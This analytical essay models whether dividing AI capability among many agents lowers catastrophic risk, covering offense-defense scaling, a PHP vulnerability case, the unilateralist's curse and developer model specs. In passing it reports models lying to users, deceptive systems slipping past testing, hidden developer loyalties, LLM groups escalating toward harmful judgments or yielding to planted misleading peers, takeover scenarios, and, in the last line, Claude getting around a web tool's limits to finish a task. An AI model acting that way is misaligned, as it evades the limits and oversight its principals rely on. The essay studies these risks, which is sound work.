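The offense-defense balance can mean several things, including how difficult attacks are and how much damage they do (*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, 2025). The balance also changes with how much both sides invest. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019), Garfinkel and Dafoe found that in simple models of invasions and software attacks, growing investment on both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

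In the invasion model, an army defends a border with, for example, ten possible points of attack. It doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its forces evenly, while the attacker concentrates on a few points. At most one unit of force fits at each point, and the attacker needs twice the defender's local strength to break through. If both armies have one unit, the defender can place only 0.1 at each point, and 0.8 units of the attacking force get through. With two units each, 1.2 get through. With four units each, 0.8 get through, and with five, none do, because the defender is strong enough at every point.

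Software flaws follow a similar pattern. Let N be the total number of flaws in a system, A the number that the attacker finds and D the number that the defenders find and fix. If the two sides search independently, the attacker can expect to hold

A × (1 − D/N)

flaws that the defenders don't know about. The table applies this to a system with 1,000 flaws. It compares an attacker who invests as much as the defenders with one who has only 1% of the two sides' combined resources.

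| Flaws the defenders find | Unknown flaws held by an equal attacker | Unknown flaws held by a 1% attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 0.9 |
| 500 | 250 | 2.5 |
| 900 | 90 | 0.9 |
| 990 | 9.9 | 0.1 |

The small attacker holds about a hundredth as many secret flaws as the equal one, so its smaller share of capability does limit it, but it may need only one flaw. It can expect to hold at least one if the defenders have found between about 110 and 890 of the 1,000. In a system with only 100 flaws, it would never expect to hold one. Small attackers therefore have more opportunities in large, complicated software than in simpler software.

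In the model, nobody adds new flaws and the two sides find flaws independently. Garfinkel and Dafoe note that automated tools may lead both sides to the same flaws, which would favour the defender. They expect defence to gain a decisive advantage only if defenders can find most of the flaws in their systems faster than new ones appear. They doubt that missile defence follows the same pattern, although defence against drone swarms might.

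Finding a flaw is also easier than getting everyone to install the fix. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) stresses that high investment favours defence only if companies actually invest. An attacker who spends a little benefits from better tools immediately, even while defenders who spend nothing get no benefit from them.

### Estimating reach in one domain

Four factors give a rough estimate of how much damage one agent can do: the resources an attack requires, how fast it spreads, how long repairs take, and how many people depend on the same system.

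The capability an attack requires determines which agents can carry it out alone. Suppose total capability is 100 units and an attack requires 5. If ten equal agents share the total, each has 10 and can attack alone. If fifty share it, each has 2 and none can. This is the clearest way in which fragmentation limits the damage one agent can do, but it can fail in two ways. If the requirement falls to 0.1 units, even a thousand equal agents can each carry out the attack, which is the situation the vulnerable-world hypothesis describes. Three of the fifty agents could also attack by pooling their capability. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* considers such collusion especially likely between copies of one system, because they share the same goals. An assessor should therefore count as one agent any copies that would cooperate.

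Speed determines how much damage a delay allows. Some attacks need separate work on every target, so their damage grows steadily. Others spread by themselves. If the number of affected systems doubles every d hours from a starting number s, and defenders stop the attack after T hours, the number affected is

s × 2^(T/d),

up to the total number of systems that share the weakness. The table assumes a doubling time of six hours and a million vulnerable systems.

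| Time until defenders stop it | Agent that starts with 100 systems | Agent that starts with 10 systems |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1,600 | 160 |
| 3 days | 409,600 | 40,960 |
| 4 days | 1,000,000 | 655,360 |
| 5 days | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

Starting with a tenth of the capability puts the smaller agent only about 20 hours behind. The smaller agent does a tenth of the damage if defenders respond within a day, but just as much as the larger one if they need five days. Fragmentation therefore reduces the reach of a self-spreading attack only when defenders respond quickly.

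The loss from an attack grows with both the number of systems affected and the time they take to repair. If each affected system costs its owner $1,000 a day and takes ten days to restore, an attack on 160 systems costs $1.6 million and an attack on a million costs $10 billion. The larger attack would probably cost even more, because the same engineers would have to repair everything at once and each system would be down for longer.

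The most damage one agent can do depends on how many people rely on the same software. A weakness in a component that everyone uses exposes everyone, whereas a weakness in one company's own software exposes that company and its customers. Splitting capability among a thousand agents doesn't lower the maximum damage if they all run on the same component.

The ratings below are rough judgments, and an assessor would have to replace them with estimates for the systems and agents in question.

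| Type of attack | Cost | Spread | Repair | Shared dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw in widely used software | Low once someone has found it | Hours to days | Fast for maintained systems, slow for neglected ones | Very high |
| Break-in at one company | Moderate | Little, unless it supplies others | Days to months | Usually low |
| Contagious disease | High, but may fall | Weeks to months | Months or years | Nearly everyone is exposed |
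| Attack with drones | Grows with the number of drones | None | Months or years | Low, except for power grids and similar targets |
| False information | Low | Hours | Uncertain | High on large platforms |

Drone attacks come closest to what defenders of fragmentation have in mind, because the damage depends on how many drones the agent can afford. Disease and shared software are the hardest cases for these defenders, because something that starts small can do very large damage.

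### The PHP flaws of October 2026

In October 2026, PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites, needed emergency fixes for two critical flaws, together known as PHP2Shell. According to early accounts collected in *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026), an attacker could run code on a vulnerable server without logging in, then steal data, alter the site or leave a hidden way back in. News of the flaws leaked before the fixes were ready.

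Three of the four factors were as bad as they could reasonably be. Anyone who knew the method could attack with few resources, automated tools could try it on many sites quickly, and most of the web depended on PHP. The fourth factor, repair, was better. PHP's developers released emergency fixes for four recent versions on 21 October, and Kerner (2026) described mass patching worldwide in *PHP2Shell explained*. Some sites also went into maintenance mode, possibly as a precaution, according to one of the accounts Tsai collected.

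Attackers still had a head start. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dated the first known attempt to 17 October, four days before the fixes. Amazon had found it in MadPot, its network of decoy systems. *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (Arghire, 2026) reported that several security companies had also seen attempts before the fixes came out. *PHP releases emergency fixes* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that some of the world's biggest websites said hackers had targeted them.

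Accounts of what followed seem to conflict. Arghire described "mass activity" soon after the release of the fixes, whereas SC Media UK's article was titled *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. Most likely, many people were scanning for vulnerable servers and trying the attack, but few of the attempts on real sites succeeded or became known. A count of attempts would therefore greatly overstate the damage.

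This gives defenders of fragmentation some encouragement. Many separate organisations watched for attacks, shared what they saw and repaired their own systems, and the visible damage was far less than the number of exposed sites would have allowed. But PHP's developers knew of the flaws and released fixes four days after the first known attempt to exploit them. If a hostile agent had found the flaws and kept them secret, the developers would not have known what to fix.

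It is also hard to tell what limited the damage. Fast patching, temporary closures and the difficulty of turning a flaw into a reliable attack could each explain it. The absence of reported mass attacks doesn't rule out hidden ones, because an intruder who has left a way back in may not use it for months.

The repairs were also incomplete. Arghire noted that many servers run outdated versions of PHP, and the emergency fixes covered only recent ones. Even if 95% of PHP sites had installed a fix, 3.5% of all websites would still have been exposed. On 26 October, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug* that another flaw could let attackers run code on a server and was not getting an emergency patch.

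## Working out whether dividing power lowers the total risk

Dividing power among more agents reduces the damage each can do but increases the number that could do it. Whether the total risk falls depends on how damage varies with an agent's share of total capability. The simple model below shows how, using illustrative numbers rather than estimates for any real population.

We assume that N agents hold equal shares of all capability, and that each has a probability p of attempting a drastic step in a given year, independently of the others. At first, we also assume that nobody stops them. In every example, p is 1%.

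### When damage is proportional to share

Suppose an agent with a tenth of all capability can destroy a tenth of everything there is to lose. If the total is L, each agent destroys L/N with probability p, and the expected loss in a year is

N × p × (L/N) = p × L.

N cancels out. The expected loss is 1% of L whether one agent holds all the capability or a thousand agents share it.

Division does change the size and frequency of losses. A single agent destroys all of L about once a century and causes no loss in other years. With 100 agents, some loss occurs in 63% of years, but it is usually 1% or 2% of L, and a loss of 10% or more occurs less than once in a million years. All of L is lost in one year only if every agent acts, and the chance of that is one in 10,000 with two agents and one in 100 million with four.

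Fragmentation makes a civilisation more likely to survive here, even though it does not reduce the average damage, because people can rebuild after losing 2% but not after losing everything.

### When catastrophe takes a minimum share

Now suppose a catastrophe requires 5% of all capability. Any agent with that much can cause one alone, and smaller agents can cause one if enough of them happen to act in the same year.

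| Agents | Share of each | Attempts needed | Chance of catastrophe in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1 | 1.0% |
| 10 | 10% | 1 | 9.6% |
| 20 | 5% | 1 | 18.2% |
| 21 | 4.8% | 2 | 1.9% |
| 40 | 2.5% | 2 | 6.1% |
| 41 | 2.4% | 3 | 0.8% |
| 100 | 1% | 5 | 0.3% |

Dividing power among up to 20 agents only increases the risk. At 21 agents the risk drops by about nine-tenths, because no agent is then capable enough to act alone. That is still nearly twice the risk from a single agent, and the risk rises again until a third attempt becomes necessary. It stays below 1% only from 61 agents onwards.

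The figure for 21 agents assumes that two unconnected attempts combine if they happen in the same year. If they had to happen in the same week, the chance would be about 0.04%.

The required share can also fall. If better technology halves it to 2.5%, each of the 21 agents can act alone again, and the risk returns to about 19%. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups* predicts this kind of fall. It argues that rival developers, and eventually makers of open models, will match the offensive abilities of Anthropic's Mythos, and that the smallest group able to cause targeted political disruption will then shrink considerably. When a population is just past the threshold, even a small fall in the required share would let its agents act alone again. Each time the required share halves, the number of agents has to double to keep every agent below it.

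If the required share fell below 1%, even endless division would not help. In a very large population with p at 1%, the agents that make an attempt in a given year together hold about 1% of all capability. That is well short of the required 5%, so the risk approaches zero as N grows. If the requirement were 0.5%, the risk would instead approach 100%, provided that separate attempts add up.

Real shares are unequal, so an assessor should count only the agents at or above the threshold. If the threshold is 5% of total capability, at most 20 agents can reach it. If one company holds 30% of capability and seventy others hold 1% each, the risk is about 1.1%, nearly all of it from the large company.

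### When agents fail together or join forces

Once no agent can act alone, the assumption that agents fail independently matters more than any other in the model. Suppose a tenth of each agent's 1% annual risk comes from a shared flaw of the kind Reid and colleagues describe, and that this flaw makes all the agents fail at once. Then there is a 0.1% chance each year that all capability turns to the same harmful purpose, and adding agents cannot bring the risk below that level.

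Alliances undo fragmentation more directly. If 100 agents form ten blocs that each hold 10% of capability, and each bloc acts as one agent with the usual 1% chance of an attempt, the risk rises from 0.3% to 9.6%, the same as for ten large agents.

### When any agent can cause a catastrophe

If the required share is so small that every agent meets it, the risk grows with N, to 9.6% for ten agents and 63% for a hundred. Only interception can then make a larger population as safe as a smaller one with the same p.

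Let c be the chance that others stop an attempt. Each agent then succeeds with probability p × (1 − c). For N agents to be no more dangerous than one agent that nobody can stop, c must be about

1 − 1/N.

Others must therefore stop 90% of attempts if there are ten agents, 99% if there are a hundred and 99.9% if there are a thousand.

Each added agent can also guard against the others, which is the best argument for fragmentation in this situation. Suppose each of the other agents has an independent 10% chance of noticing and stopping an attempt. The table compares this case with one where no attempts are stopped and one where a shared blind spot hides 5% of attempts from all the other agents.

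| Agents | No interception | Independent guards | Guards with a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 3.8% | 4.1% |
| 20 | 18% | 2.7% | 3.5% |
| 50 | 39% | 0.3% | 2.7% |
| 100 | 63% | 0.003% | 4.9% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | almost 0% | 39% |

With independent guards, the risk peaks at nine or ten agents and falls below the single agent's 1% at 35. With a shared blind spot, it falls only to about 2.6%, at around 40 agents, and then climbs because new agents add attempts that no guard can see. A small blind spot adds little to the risk in a group of ten but accounts for most of it in a group of a thousand.

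When small agents can't do harm in proportion to their size, dividing power lowers the risk of catastrophe only if each agent ends up with too little power to cause one, the power needed to cause one doesn't fall, and the agents don't fail together or form alliances. Where any agent can cause a catastrophe, prevention depends on very reliable interception instead.

### One controller instead of many

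In the model, putting all capability under one controller gives a risk of 1%, lower than for any larger population whose members can each cause a catastrophe and face no interception. But that controller has full reach, and nobody else has the capability to stop it if it makes a mistake.

The comparison also assumes that a single controller is as careful as each of the many agents. A controller could be much less careful than each of ten agents who can all act alone and still be safer than the group, as long as its p stayed below 9.6%. To be safer than 100 independent agents with 1% of capability each, it would need a p below about 0.3%.

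A single controller would probably also run many AI agents, each of which can make mistakes. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) examines organisations, such as banks, energy providers and government departments, whose agents are all under common governance. It concludes that errors can still cascade from one agent to another and that similar agents can still fail together. Many chances of error therefore remain under a single owner, although an owner with authority over every agent may find it easier to shut them all down.

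The total risk also depends on how long a controller stays in power. A controller with a 1% chance of disaster each year has a 39% chance of at least one within 50 years, so a low yearly risk does not keep the total risk low if nobody can replace the controller.

### Forethought on a single Western project

In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), the research group Forethought considers whether Western AGI development, which it mostly equates with American development, should become a single project. Its best guess is that centralising would probably be net bad because it would concentrate power, but the group stresses that the answer is very unclear.

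Forethought expects a single project to raise the risk of a coup and a permanent dictatorship, mainly because it would face fewer checks. Rival developers have the expertise and the incentive to expose one another's malpractice. Competition also forces them to sell advanced systems, which makes the rest of the world more capable. A single project could keep its best systems for itself. It could also hide "secret loyalties" (undetected biases towards the interests of the developer or a small clique) more easily, because fewer independent experts could examine the systems. Its close ties to the US government would remove another independent centre of power.

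Rules could require a single project to sell access or could limit its legal powers. Forethought thinks such rules would be less robust than competition because policies are easier to reverse. Companies with rivals have a reason to keep selling access, since their customers could otherwise switch to a rival, and a monopoly doesn't face that pressure.

Centralising would also reduce racing between Western companies, and so weaken their incentive to neglect safety. Forethought doubts that the gain would be large, because regulation could slow several companies, teams within one project might still race, and competition can encourage developers to publish safety research or scrutinise each other's systems.

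The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooled computing power might give the United States a longer lead and more time to pause before building superintelligence. But bureaucracy might slow the project, and China might respond by centralising its own work, trying harder to steal model weights or even blockading Taiwan. Pausing would also be politically harder if the government had justified the project as a way to beat China.

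Forethought says its view of centralising would improve if only a single project could be made secure, if regulation failed to slow several companies, if China could not speed up much in response, or if someone designed reliable limits on a single project's power. Its view would also improve if an AI takeover or the spread of world-ending technology were a greater danger than the concentration of power. Forethought's researchers put the chance of doom from misaligned AI below 10%, which they say is lower than many people's estimates.

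Even if everyone agreed on how centralising would change the probability of each catastrophe, the decision would still depend on how bad each one would be. Suppose centralising cut the chance of an AI takeover by two percentage points and raised the chance of a permanent dictatorship by five. It would be worth doing only if a takeover were more than two and a half times as bad as a dictatorship. The model above can't be used to make that comparison because it counts every catastrophe as equally bad.

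### Does one theft undo the division?

Model theft adds an agent without dividing power, because the thief gets a copy as capable as the original. Forethought thinks a single project would be harder to steal from, because it would have fewer security systems to defend and more resources to defend them. But it would also attract earlier and more serious attacks.

When the post appeared on a forum as *Should there be just one western AGI project*, a commenter objected that several projects are only as secure as the weakest of them. In the commenter's example, an attack on a single project has a 50% chance of success. Splitting the attackers' effort among three projects lowers the chance of success against each to 33%, but raises the chance that at least one attack succeeds to 70%. To match the security of the single project, each of the three would have to lower an attack's chance of success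 to about 21%.

Forethought's side accepted that a single project would probably have better security, but replied that the relevant question is whether several projects can be secure enough for the risk they pose. One of its researchers expected the US government to be able to protect two to five projects very well. If so, the argument for merging them is weak, but nobody in the exchange offered evidence that the government could do this.

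A single project might also have more people who could leak its secrets. Three laboratories that each employ 100 people have 300 staff in total, whereas a national project to beat China might employ 1,000.

### One good apple or one bad apple

The same commenter made a broader case for fewer projects, comparing building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn that holds both aligned systems, whose goals fit human interests, and misaligned ones. More projects mean more draws, and so a greater chance of drawing a misaligned system. The commenter believed that destroying humanity is easier than protecting it, so an aligned system drawn three months before a misaligned one would help little. Unlike the unilateralist's curse, this argument doesn't depend on the projects disagreeing about anything, because each project takes a separate risk.

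A Forethought researcher answered that one responsible laboratory might be enough to make the others safe. It could find an alignment method that others can use, or produce convincing evidence that ordinary training makes AI systems seek power. The researcher preferred having five projects, two of which have solved alignment, to having one project with a two-in-five chance of solving it.

That example is more favourable than it looks, because it assumes that exactly two projects succeed. If each project independently has a 40% chance, the possible outcomes are:

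| Projects | All aligned | Some aligned, some not | None aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | – | 60% |
| 2 | 16% | 48% | 36% |
| 5 | 1% | 91% | 8% |

Five projects raise the chance of a good outcome from 40% to 92% if one aligned system is enough to save everyone, but lower it to 1% if one misaligned system is enough to ruin everything. The disagreement is therefore almost entirely about what happens when some systems are aligned and others are not. Five projects are better than one if such a mix turns out well more than about 43% of the time, and two are better than one if it does so more than half the time. Shared training methods would weaken the arguments on both sides.

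The Forethought researcher thought that the "one good apple" effect would far outweigh the opposing one at current capabilities and for the next few years, but that this could reverse once AI could design world-ending weapons. In the model, this would mean that the share needed for a catastrophe had fallen so low that any agent met it. The researcher later became more worried about racing and judged that two projects were probably better than either one or six.

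Having two projects can be better than having one or six, even without racing. Suppose each project has a 90% chance of success, and a world where some projects succeed and others fail turns out well 60% of the time. One project then gives a 90% chance of a good outcome, two give 92%, and six give 81%. The second project is a useful backup for the first, while further projects mostly add chances of failure.

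The commenter and the researcher also discussed the hope that customers would reward safer companies. The commenter observed that several companies had released models that lied to users, and that many people, including the commenter, had switched to those models because they were more capable. The researcher agreed that this was evidence against the hope, but doubted that a government-led project would do much better by default. A badly misaligned system might also behave well in everyday use, so customers would see no reason to leave.

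### The case for many centres of power

*Multipolar AI is Underrated* argues that people too readily assume a single controller is safer. The essay comes from the Foresight Institute, which funds research on decentralised AI. A "multipolar" world has many centres of power, and a "unipolar" world has one. Several of the essay's arguments challenge the idea that a single controller would have a low p.

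People inside the organisation would compete fiercely because the winner would control everything, and the ruthless would have an advantage. The organisation would also spend less on testing its AI systems than a whole field of rivals would, and deceptive systems would be more likely to get past it. Outsiders would have a strong incentive to attack or blackmail it, since one success would give them control of everything. The essay adds that unipolar rule has historically coincided with totalitarianism and severe human rights abuses. That record is a warning, but it comes from human governments and is weak evidence of how often an AI controller would make an honest mistake.

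The transition to a single controller may itself be dangerous. Several rival states already hold weapons that can destroy civilisation, and according to the essay, a credible takeover attempt could provoke them to strike first. A model that compares one controller with many leaves out this danger because it starts with the controller already in place.

The essay's most concrete example of safe division is seL4, a small operating-system core that controls what each part of a computer system can reach. A component can use a piece of memory only if it has explicit permission, and mathematical proofs show that seL4 enforces this rule. An attacker who breaks into one component therefore gains little access to the others. This resembles the minimum-share case, with the threshold built into the system. Societies have no comparable proof that a small company or AI agent will stay harmless.

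The essay concedes that many centres of power bring dangers of their own. AI could spread the means to make biological weapons or launch major cyberattacks, any agent might attempt a takeover, and groups can get stuck in outcomes that none of their members want. The essay calls the first danger "small-kills-all" and weighs it against the single points of failure in a unipolar world, without claiming to know which is worse. A commenter noted another advantage of having several powerful systems, which is that people too weak to defeat either of two superintelligent systems might still decide an even fight between them.

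The main disagreements come down to four assumptions:

| Question | Arguments for one project assume | Arguments for several assume |
|---|---|---|
| How often would a single controller act badly? | Seldom, because no Western rival is pushing it to hurry | More often, because it attracts ruthless people and faces few checks |
| How much capability does a catastrophe take? | So little that one misaligned system is enough | More than a small agent has, at least for some years |
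| Can others stop an attempt? | Rarely, because attack is easier than defence | Often, because capable rivals can detect and resist it |
| Which outcome is worse or more likely? | AI takeover or the spread of deadly technology | Permanent rule by a small group |

Some proposals combine concentrated and divided power. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) examines the idea that governments should develop AGI together. They could check one another inside a single project, but any of them might also try to seize it or pass its secrets to a project at home.

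Forethought's earlier post suggests two other arrangements. A single project could do only the initial training and safety testing, then share models nearly as capable as its best with many private companies. Or several projects could continue, but each would need a central body's approval to train a much more capable system. Both arrangements separate the number of parties that can take the most dangerous step from the number that hold enough capability to resist the others. The simple model uses N for both.

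## Rules of restraint that agents can follow themselves

A population of agents can become safer, without any change in who holds power, if its members act alone less often. Bostrom and colleagues propose the principle of conformity for this purpose, as a remedy for the unilateralist's curse. Agents decide how far to hold back before anyone knows whether the step is good, so the principle improves their average results but doesn't guarantee the right answer in any one case. When any one agent can veto a step, the same principle means that each should use its veto less readily.

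### Sharing, adjusting and deferring

Agents can follow the principle in three ways. The most direct is to share evidence and reasoning before anyone decides. If five agents have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, the error in their average estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.45. At V* = −1, the chance that this average makes the harmful step look beneficial is 1.3%, compared with 16% for one agent's estimate.

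Sharing is often impractical. Agents may not know that the others exist, and sometimes telling them is itself the drastic step. A scientist who has found a way to make a virus more contagious can't circulate the method for comment without spreading it. Agents may also still disagree after a full discussion. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that perfectly rational agents with the same starting beliefs must agree once they all know one another's conclusions, but real agents seldom start from the same beliefs.

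An agent that can't communicate with the others can still adjust its own estimate to allow for the possibility that it is the most optimistic member of the group. Experienced bidders do something similar when they offer less than they think an item is worth to avoid the winner's curse. To make this adjustment, the agent has to know roughly how many others could act and how reliable they are.

The remaining way is to defer in action while continuing to disagree in thought. An agent may go on believing that a step would do good, yet leave the decision to the group or to someone with authority. Bostrom and colleagues suggest several rules for this:

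- Obey existing laws and customs if they would prevent the curse.
- Hold a majority vote among those able to act, and accept the result.
- Where a vote is impossible, imagine one, and act only if the majority would be in favour.

Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting only the tallest agent decide, would help because the group would have one chance of error instead of many. However, nothing would then protect the group from that agent's poor judgment.

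Customs can work without legal force. In 2003 a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for information that others could misuse, after two studies that some people thought might help makers of biological weapons. An author who was unusually optimistic about the risks then also had to convince an editor. National laws are less useful for an action with worldwide effects, because the country that views the action most favourably will permit it. The same problem then arises among governments instead of individuals.

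### Acting as if one's choice were decisive

An agent should adjust its estimate by asking what it would believe if nobody else were willing to take the step, since its choice is decisive only in that case.

Bostrom and colleagues turn this into a threshold T, the estimate an agent needs before it acts. They assume that the true values of possible steps follow a normal distribution with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1, that errors are equally large, and that every agent knows this and uses the same threshold. At the best threshold, a decisive agent expects to gain exactly nothing:

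E(V* | own estimate = T, all other estimates below T) = 0.

A lone agent should act on any estimate above zero, but the best threshold rises to 0.54 for two agents and 1 for four. Suppose one of two agents has an estimate of 0.3. From that estimate alone, the agent should expect a true value of 0.15, because high estimates are partly due to luck. But if the other agent's estimate is below 0.54, the expected value drops to about −0.10, so the agent should not act.

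The same reasoning appears in the theory of juries. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) studied juries that can convict only if every juror agrees. In such a jury, one juror's vote matters only if all the others vote to convict. Their analysis also applies to a step that any agent can take alone, because one agent's choice matters only if all the others hold back.

Suppose a step is equally likely to be good or harmful, and the possible gain equals the possible loss. Each of 15 agents receives a private signal, favourable or unfavourable, that is right 75% of the time. If each agent followed its signal, at least one would take the step in 98.7% of the cases where it is harmful.

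Suppose an agent receives a favourable signal and the other 14 obey theirs. The agent is decisive only if all 14 received unfavourable signals. One of these cancels the agent's own signal, which leaves 13 against. The odds that the step is harmful are then 3^13 to 1, or about 1.6 million to 1, so the agent should refrain.

If all 15 agents reason this way, however, nobody ever acts, and the others' restraint no longer reveals anything about their signals. An agent with a favourable signal is then 75% sure that the step is good and has every reason to take it. The way out is for each agent to act on a favourable signal only some of the time. The right probability x makes acting and refraining equally attractive to a decisive agent:

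0.75 × (1 − 0.75x)^14 = 0.25 × (1 − 0.25x)^14.

The left side covers the case where the step is good, and the right side covers the case where it is harmful. In both cases, the agent has a favourable signal and the other 14 refrain. The solution is about 0.15, so an agent that sees a favourable signal should act only about 15% of the time.

Fifteen agents that follow this randomised rule take a harmful step 43% of the time and miss a good one 18% of the time. As the number of agents grows, these rates level off at about 42% and 19%. The chance of harm no longer approaches 100%, but it is still far too high for a drastic step. A majority vote among the same 15 agents would be wrong only 1.7% of the time. Even letting one agent decide for everyone would be better, with an error rate of 25% compared with an average of 30% under the randomised rule.

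The agents become more cautious if harm counts for more. If a harmful step does twice as much harm as a good one does good, a very large group takes the harmful step 18% of the time and misses the good one 54% of the time. If it does three times as much harm, even a lone agent expects no net gain from acting on a signal that is right 75% of the time, so nobody acts.

Few people would do this calculation, but some organisations approximate it. Hendricks and colleagues (2003) found that firms bidding in US federal auctions were good at allowing for the winner's curse. AI agents could do the arithmetic easily, but they would find it harder to learn how many other agents can act and how closely those agents' errors match their own.

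### Comparing the rules for five agents

The table applies the rules to five agents with independent, normally distributed errors. The last column gives the average benefit over many possible steps, half of them harmful, as a share of what agents with perfect knowledge would achieve. The threshold for five agents is about 1.13.

| Rule | Takes a harmful step (V* = −1) | Misses a good step (V* = +1) | Average benefit |
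|---|---|---|---|
| Each acts on its own estimate | 58% | 0.01% | 53% |
| Tallest decides | 16% | 16% | 71% |
| Each uses the higher threshold | 8% | 5% | 83% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 3% | 88% |
| All pool their estimates | 1.3% | 1.3% | 91% |

Five agents who each follow their own judgment achieve less than one agent deciding for all of them. A majority vote does nearly as well as pooling because the middle estimate decides, so one large error can't change the result. The higher threshold beats "tallest decides" here because these agents know how strong their evidence is and can act only in the strongest cases. In the example with 15 agents, a single decider beat the randomised rule because each agent saw only "favourable" or "unfavourable" and couldn't pick out the strongest cases.

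The imagined vote is not in the table because its results depend on how well agents predict one another. With perfect predictions, it matches a real vote, at 3%. But the rule doesn't help an agent that knows only its own estimate. If that estimate is +1, its best guess of another agent's estimate is +0.5, so it will predict a majority in favour and act, as it would have done without the rule. To benefit, an agent needs other information about its peers' views, such as how they decided similar cases.

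The threshold also assumes that the agents' errors are independent. Five identical copies that share one estimate are in effect a single agent, and should act on any estimate above zero. If they used the threshold of 1.13, they would miss the good step 55% of the time instead of 16%. A vote among them would add no information, because all five votes would be based on the same estimate.

Agents that hold a real vote must decide who takes part. Counting only those able to act is simple, but it can favour enthusiasts, because agents who thought the step a bad idea may never have acquired the means to take it. It also excludes the people who would bear the consequences. Including them may be impossible if they can't judge the step without learning the dangerous information it would release. Bostrom and colleagues also consider leaving out an agent that wants a vote but intends to act whatever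 the result. Such an agent would influence the others' choices without giving up its own freedom.

### Does discussion make AI agents more careful?

Sharing information reduces risk only if discussion improves judgment, and experiments with language models give reason to doubt that it does. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) gave six models a standard set of moral dilemmas. Each model rated from 1 to 7 how acceptable a decision was, first alone and then in groups of two or three copies. The groups were told to seek agreement and talked for six rounds, and then each copy gave a final rating in private.

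Groups of models were more willing than single models to accept direct harm to one person for the benefit of several. In these "personal" dilemmas, the odds of a higher rating were about 1.8 times those for a model alone (a log-odds coefficient of 0.59). Ratings did not change significantly in "impersonal" dilemmas, where the harm is indirect, such as flipping a switch that diverts danger towards someone. Pairs and groups of three shifted by similar amounts. All six models showed the effect, but for GPT-4.1 it was significant only in groups of three.

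In one discussion, two copies of a model considered a parent under enemy occupation who must hand over one child or lose both. The first copy rated handing over a child at 2. The ratings then rose to 3, 4 and 5 as each copy praised the other's reasoning and added another excuse for the decision. Each treated the other's agreement as a reason to go further, although both were the same model and neither had any new facts.

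Many drastic steps have the same justification, a definite harm now for a larger good later, so an assessor can't assume that agents will talk one another out of them. But the evidence is indirect. The models rated decisions in invented situations rather than acting, and a higher rating is not necessarily a mistake. The groups also had six rounds to reason while the single models had one, so extra reasoning may explain part of the shift.

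A deciding agent can also defer to its peers when they are plainly wrong. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) had one agent answer multiple-choice questions after reading the answers and reasons of five peers. The researchers secretly told zero to five of these peers to argue for a particular wrong answer.

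One task described people in a situation and asked a question that the description didn't settle, so the right answer was "unknown". GPT-4o's accuracy on the version about gender fell as the number of misleading peers rose:

| Misleading peers out of five | GPT-4o's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 97% |
| 2 | 96% |
| 3 | 83% |
| 4 | 38% |
| 5 | 17% |

The agent resisted a minority but not a large majority. A reasoning model, o4-mini, did little better, falling from 97% to 21%. On questions whose answer was stated in the text, Qwen2.5 14B's accuracy also fell by about ten percentage points when a single misleading peer wrote three paragraphs instead of one sentence.

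On hard science and mathematics questions, GPT-4o was right 47% of the time alone, 54% with five honest peers, and 20% with five misleading ones. The instructions caused part of this deference, because they told the deciding agent to combine the peers' answers into one conclusion and gave no hint that any might be false. The models were also much weaker than those of late 2026, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to how current agents behave.

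Deference can spread recklessness as well as restraint. Someone who controls most of a careful agent's peers, perhaps by running many copies, could persuade it to take a drastic step. One protection is a one-sided rule that lets peers talk an agent out of a drastic step but never into one, but a few misleading peers could then block useful action.

### Restraint in developers' rules

Developers can write restraint into the documents that describe how their models should behave, which reaches every copy of a model at once. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic asks Claude to be helpful while avoiding actions that are "unsafe, unethical, or deceptive". An instruction to avoid unsafe actions restrains an agent that recognises the danger, but it does not prevent the unilateralist's curse on its own, because the agent that acts is the one that has wrongly judged the action to be safe.

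OpenAI's rules address this by limiting how far a model may act on its own idea of the common good. *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, says that benefiting humanity is the company's goal but "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". Models should instead follow a chain of command that includes the Model Spec and the instructions of OpenAI, developers and users, even when some people might disagree with the result. This is close to deferring in action. OpenAI justifies it by respect for human autonomy, arguing that if it trained models to obey only the instructions it thought good for society, it would be settling moral questions for everyone.

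The October 2026 revision of the Model Spec gives models' judgment a larger role. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that models taking more consequential actions must understand human intentions and values, so that they can decide well when their instructions don't cover a situation while remaining faithful to human oversight. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm now means both respecting firm safety boundaries and accounting for foreseeable consequences.

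A firm boundary holds however good a step looks to the model, so an overoptimistic estimate can't justify crossing it, whereas weighing consequences depends on that estimate, so the most optimistic agent can still go wrong. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considered the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, but complained that many of its new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Well-meaning agents disagree most in difficult cases, so the curse is strongest there.

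Microsoft published a 37-page draft code on 14 September 2026 that aims to keep people in meaningful control of superintelligence. Revell (2026) reported in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* that the company intends the code to guide model development from 2027. The Journal reported that the draft requires models to accept shutdown, and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. The second requirement would rule out actions like Claude's in 2026, when it got around limits on a web tool to finish its work.

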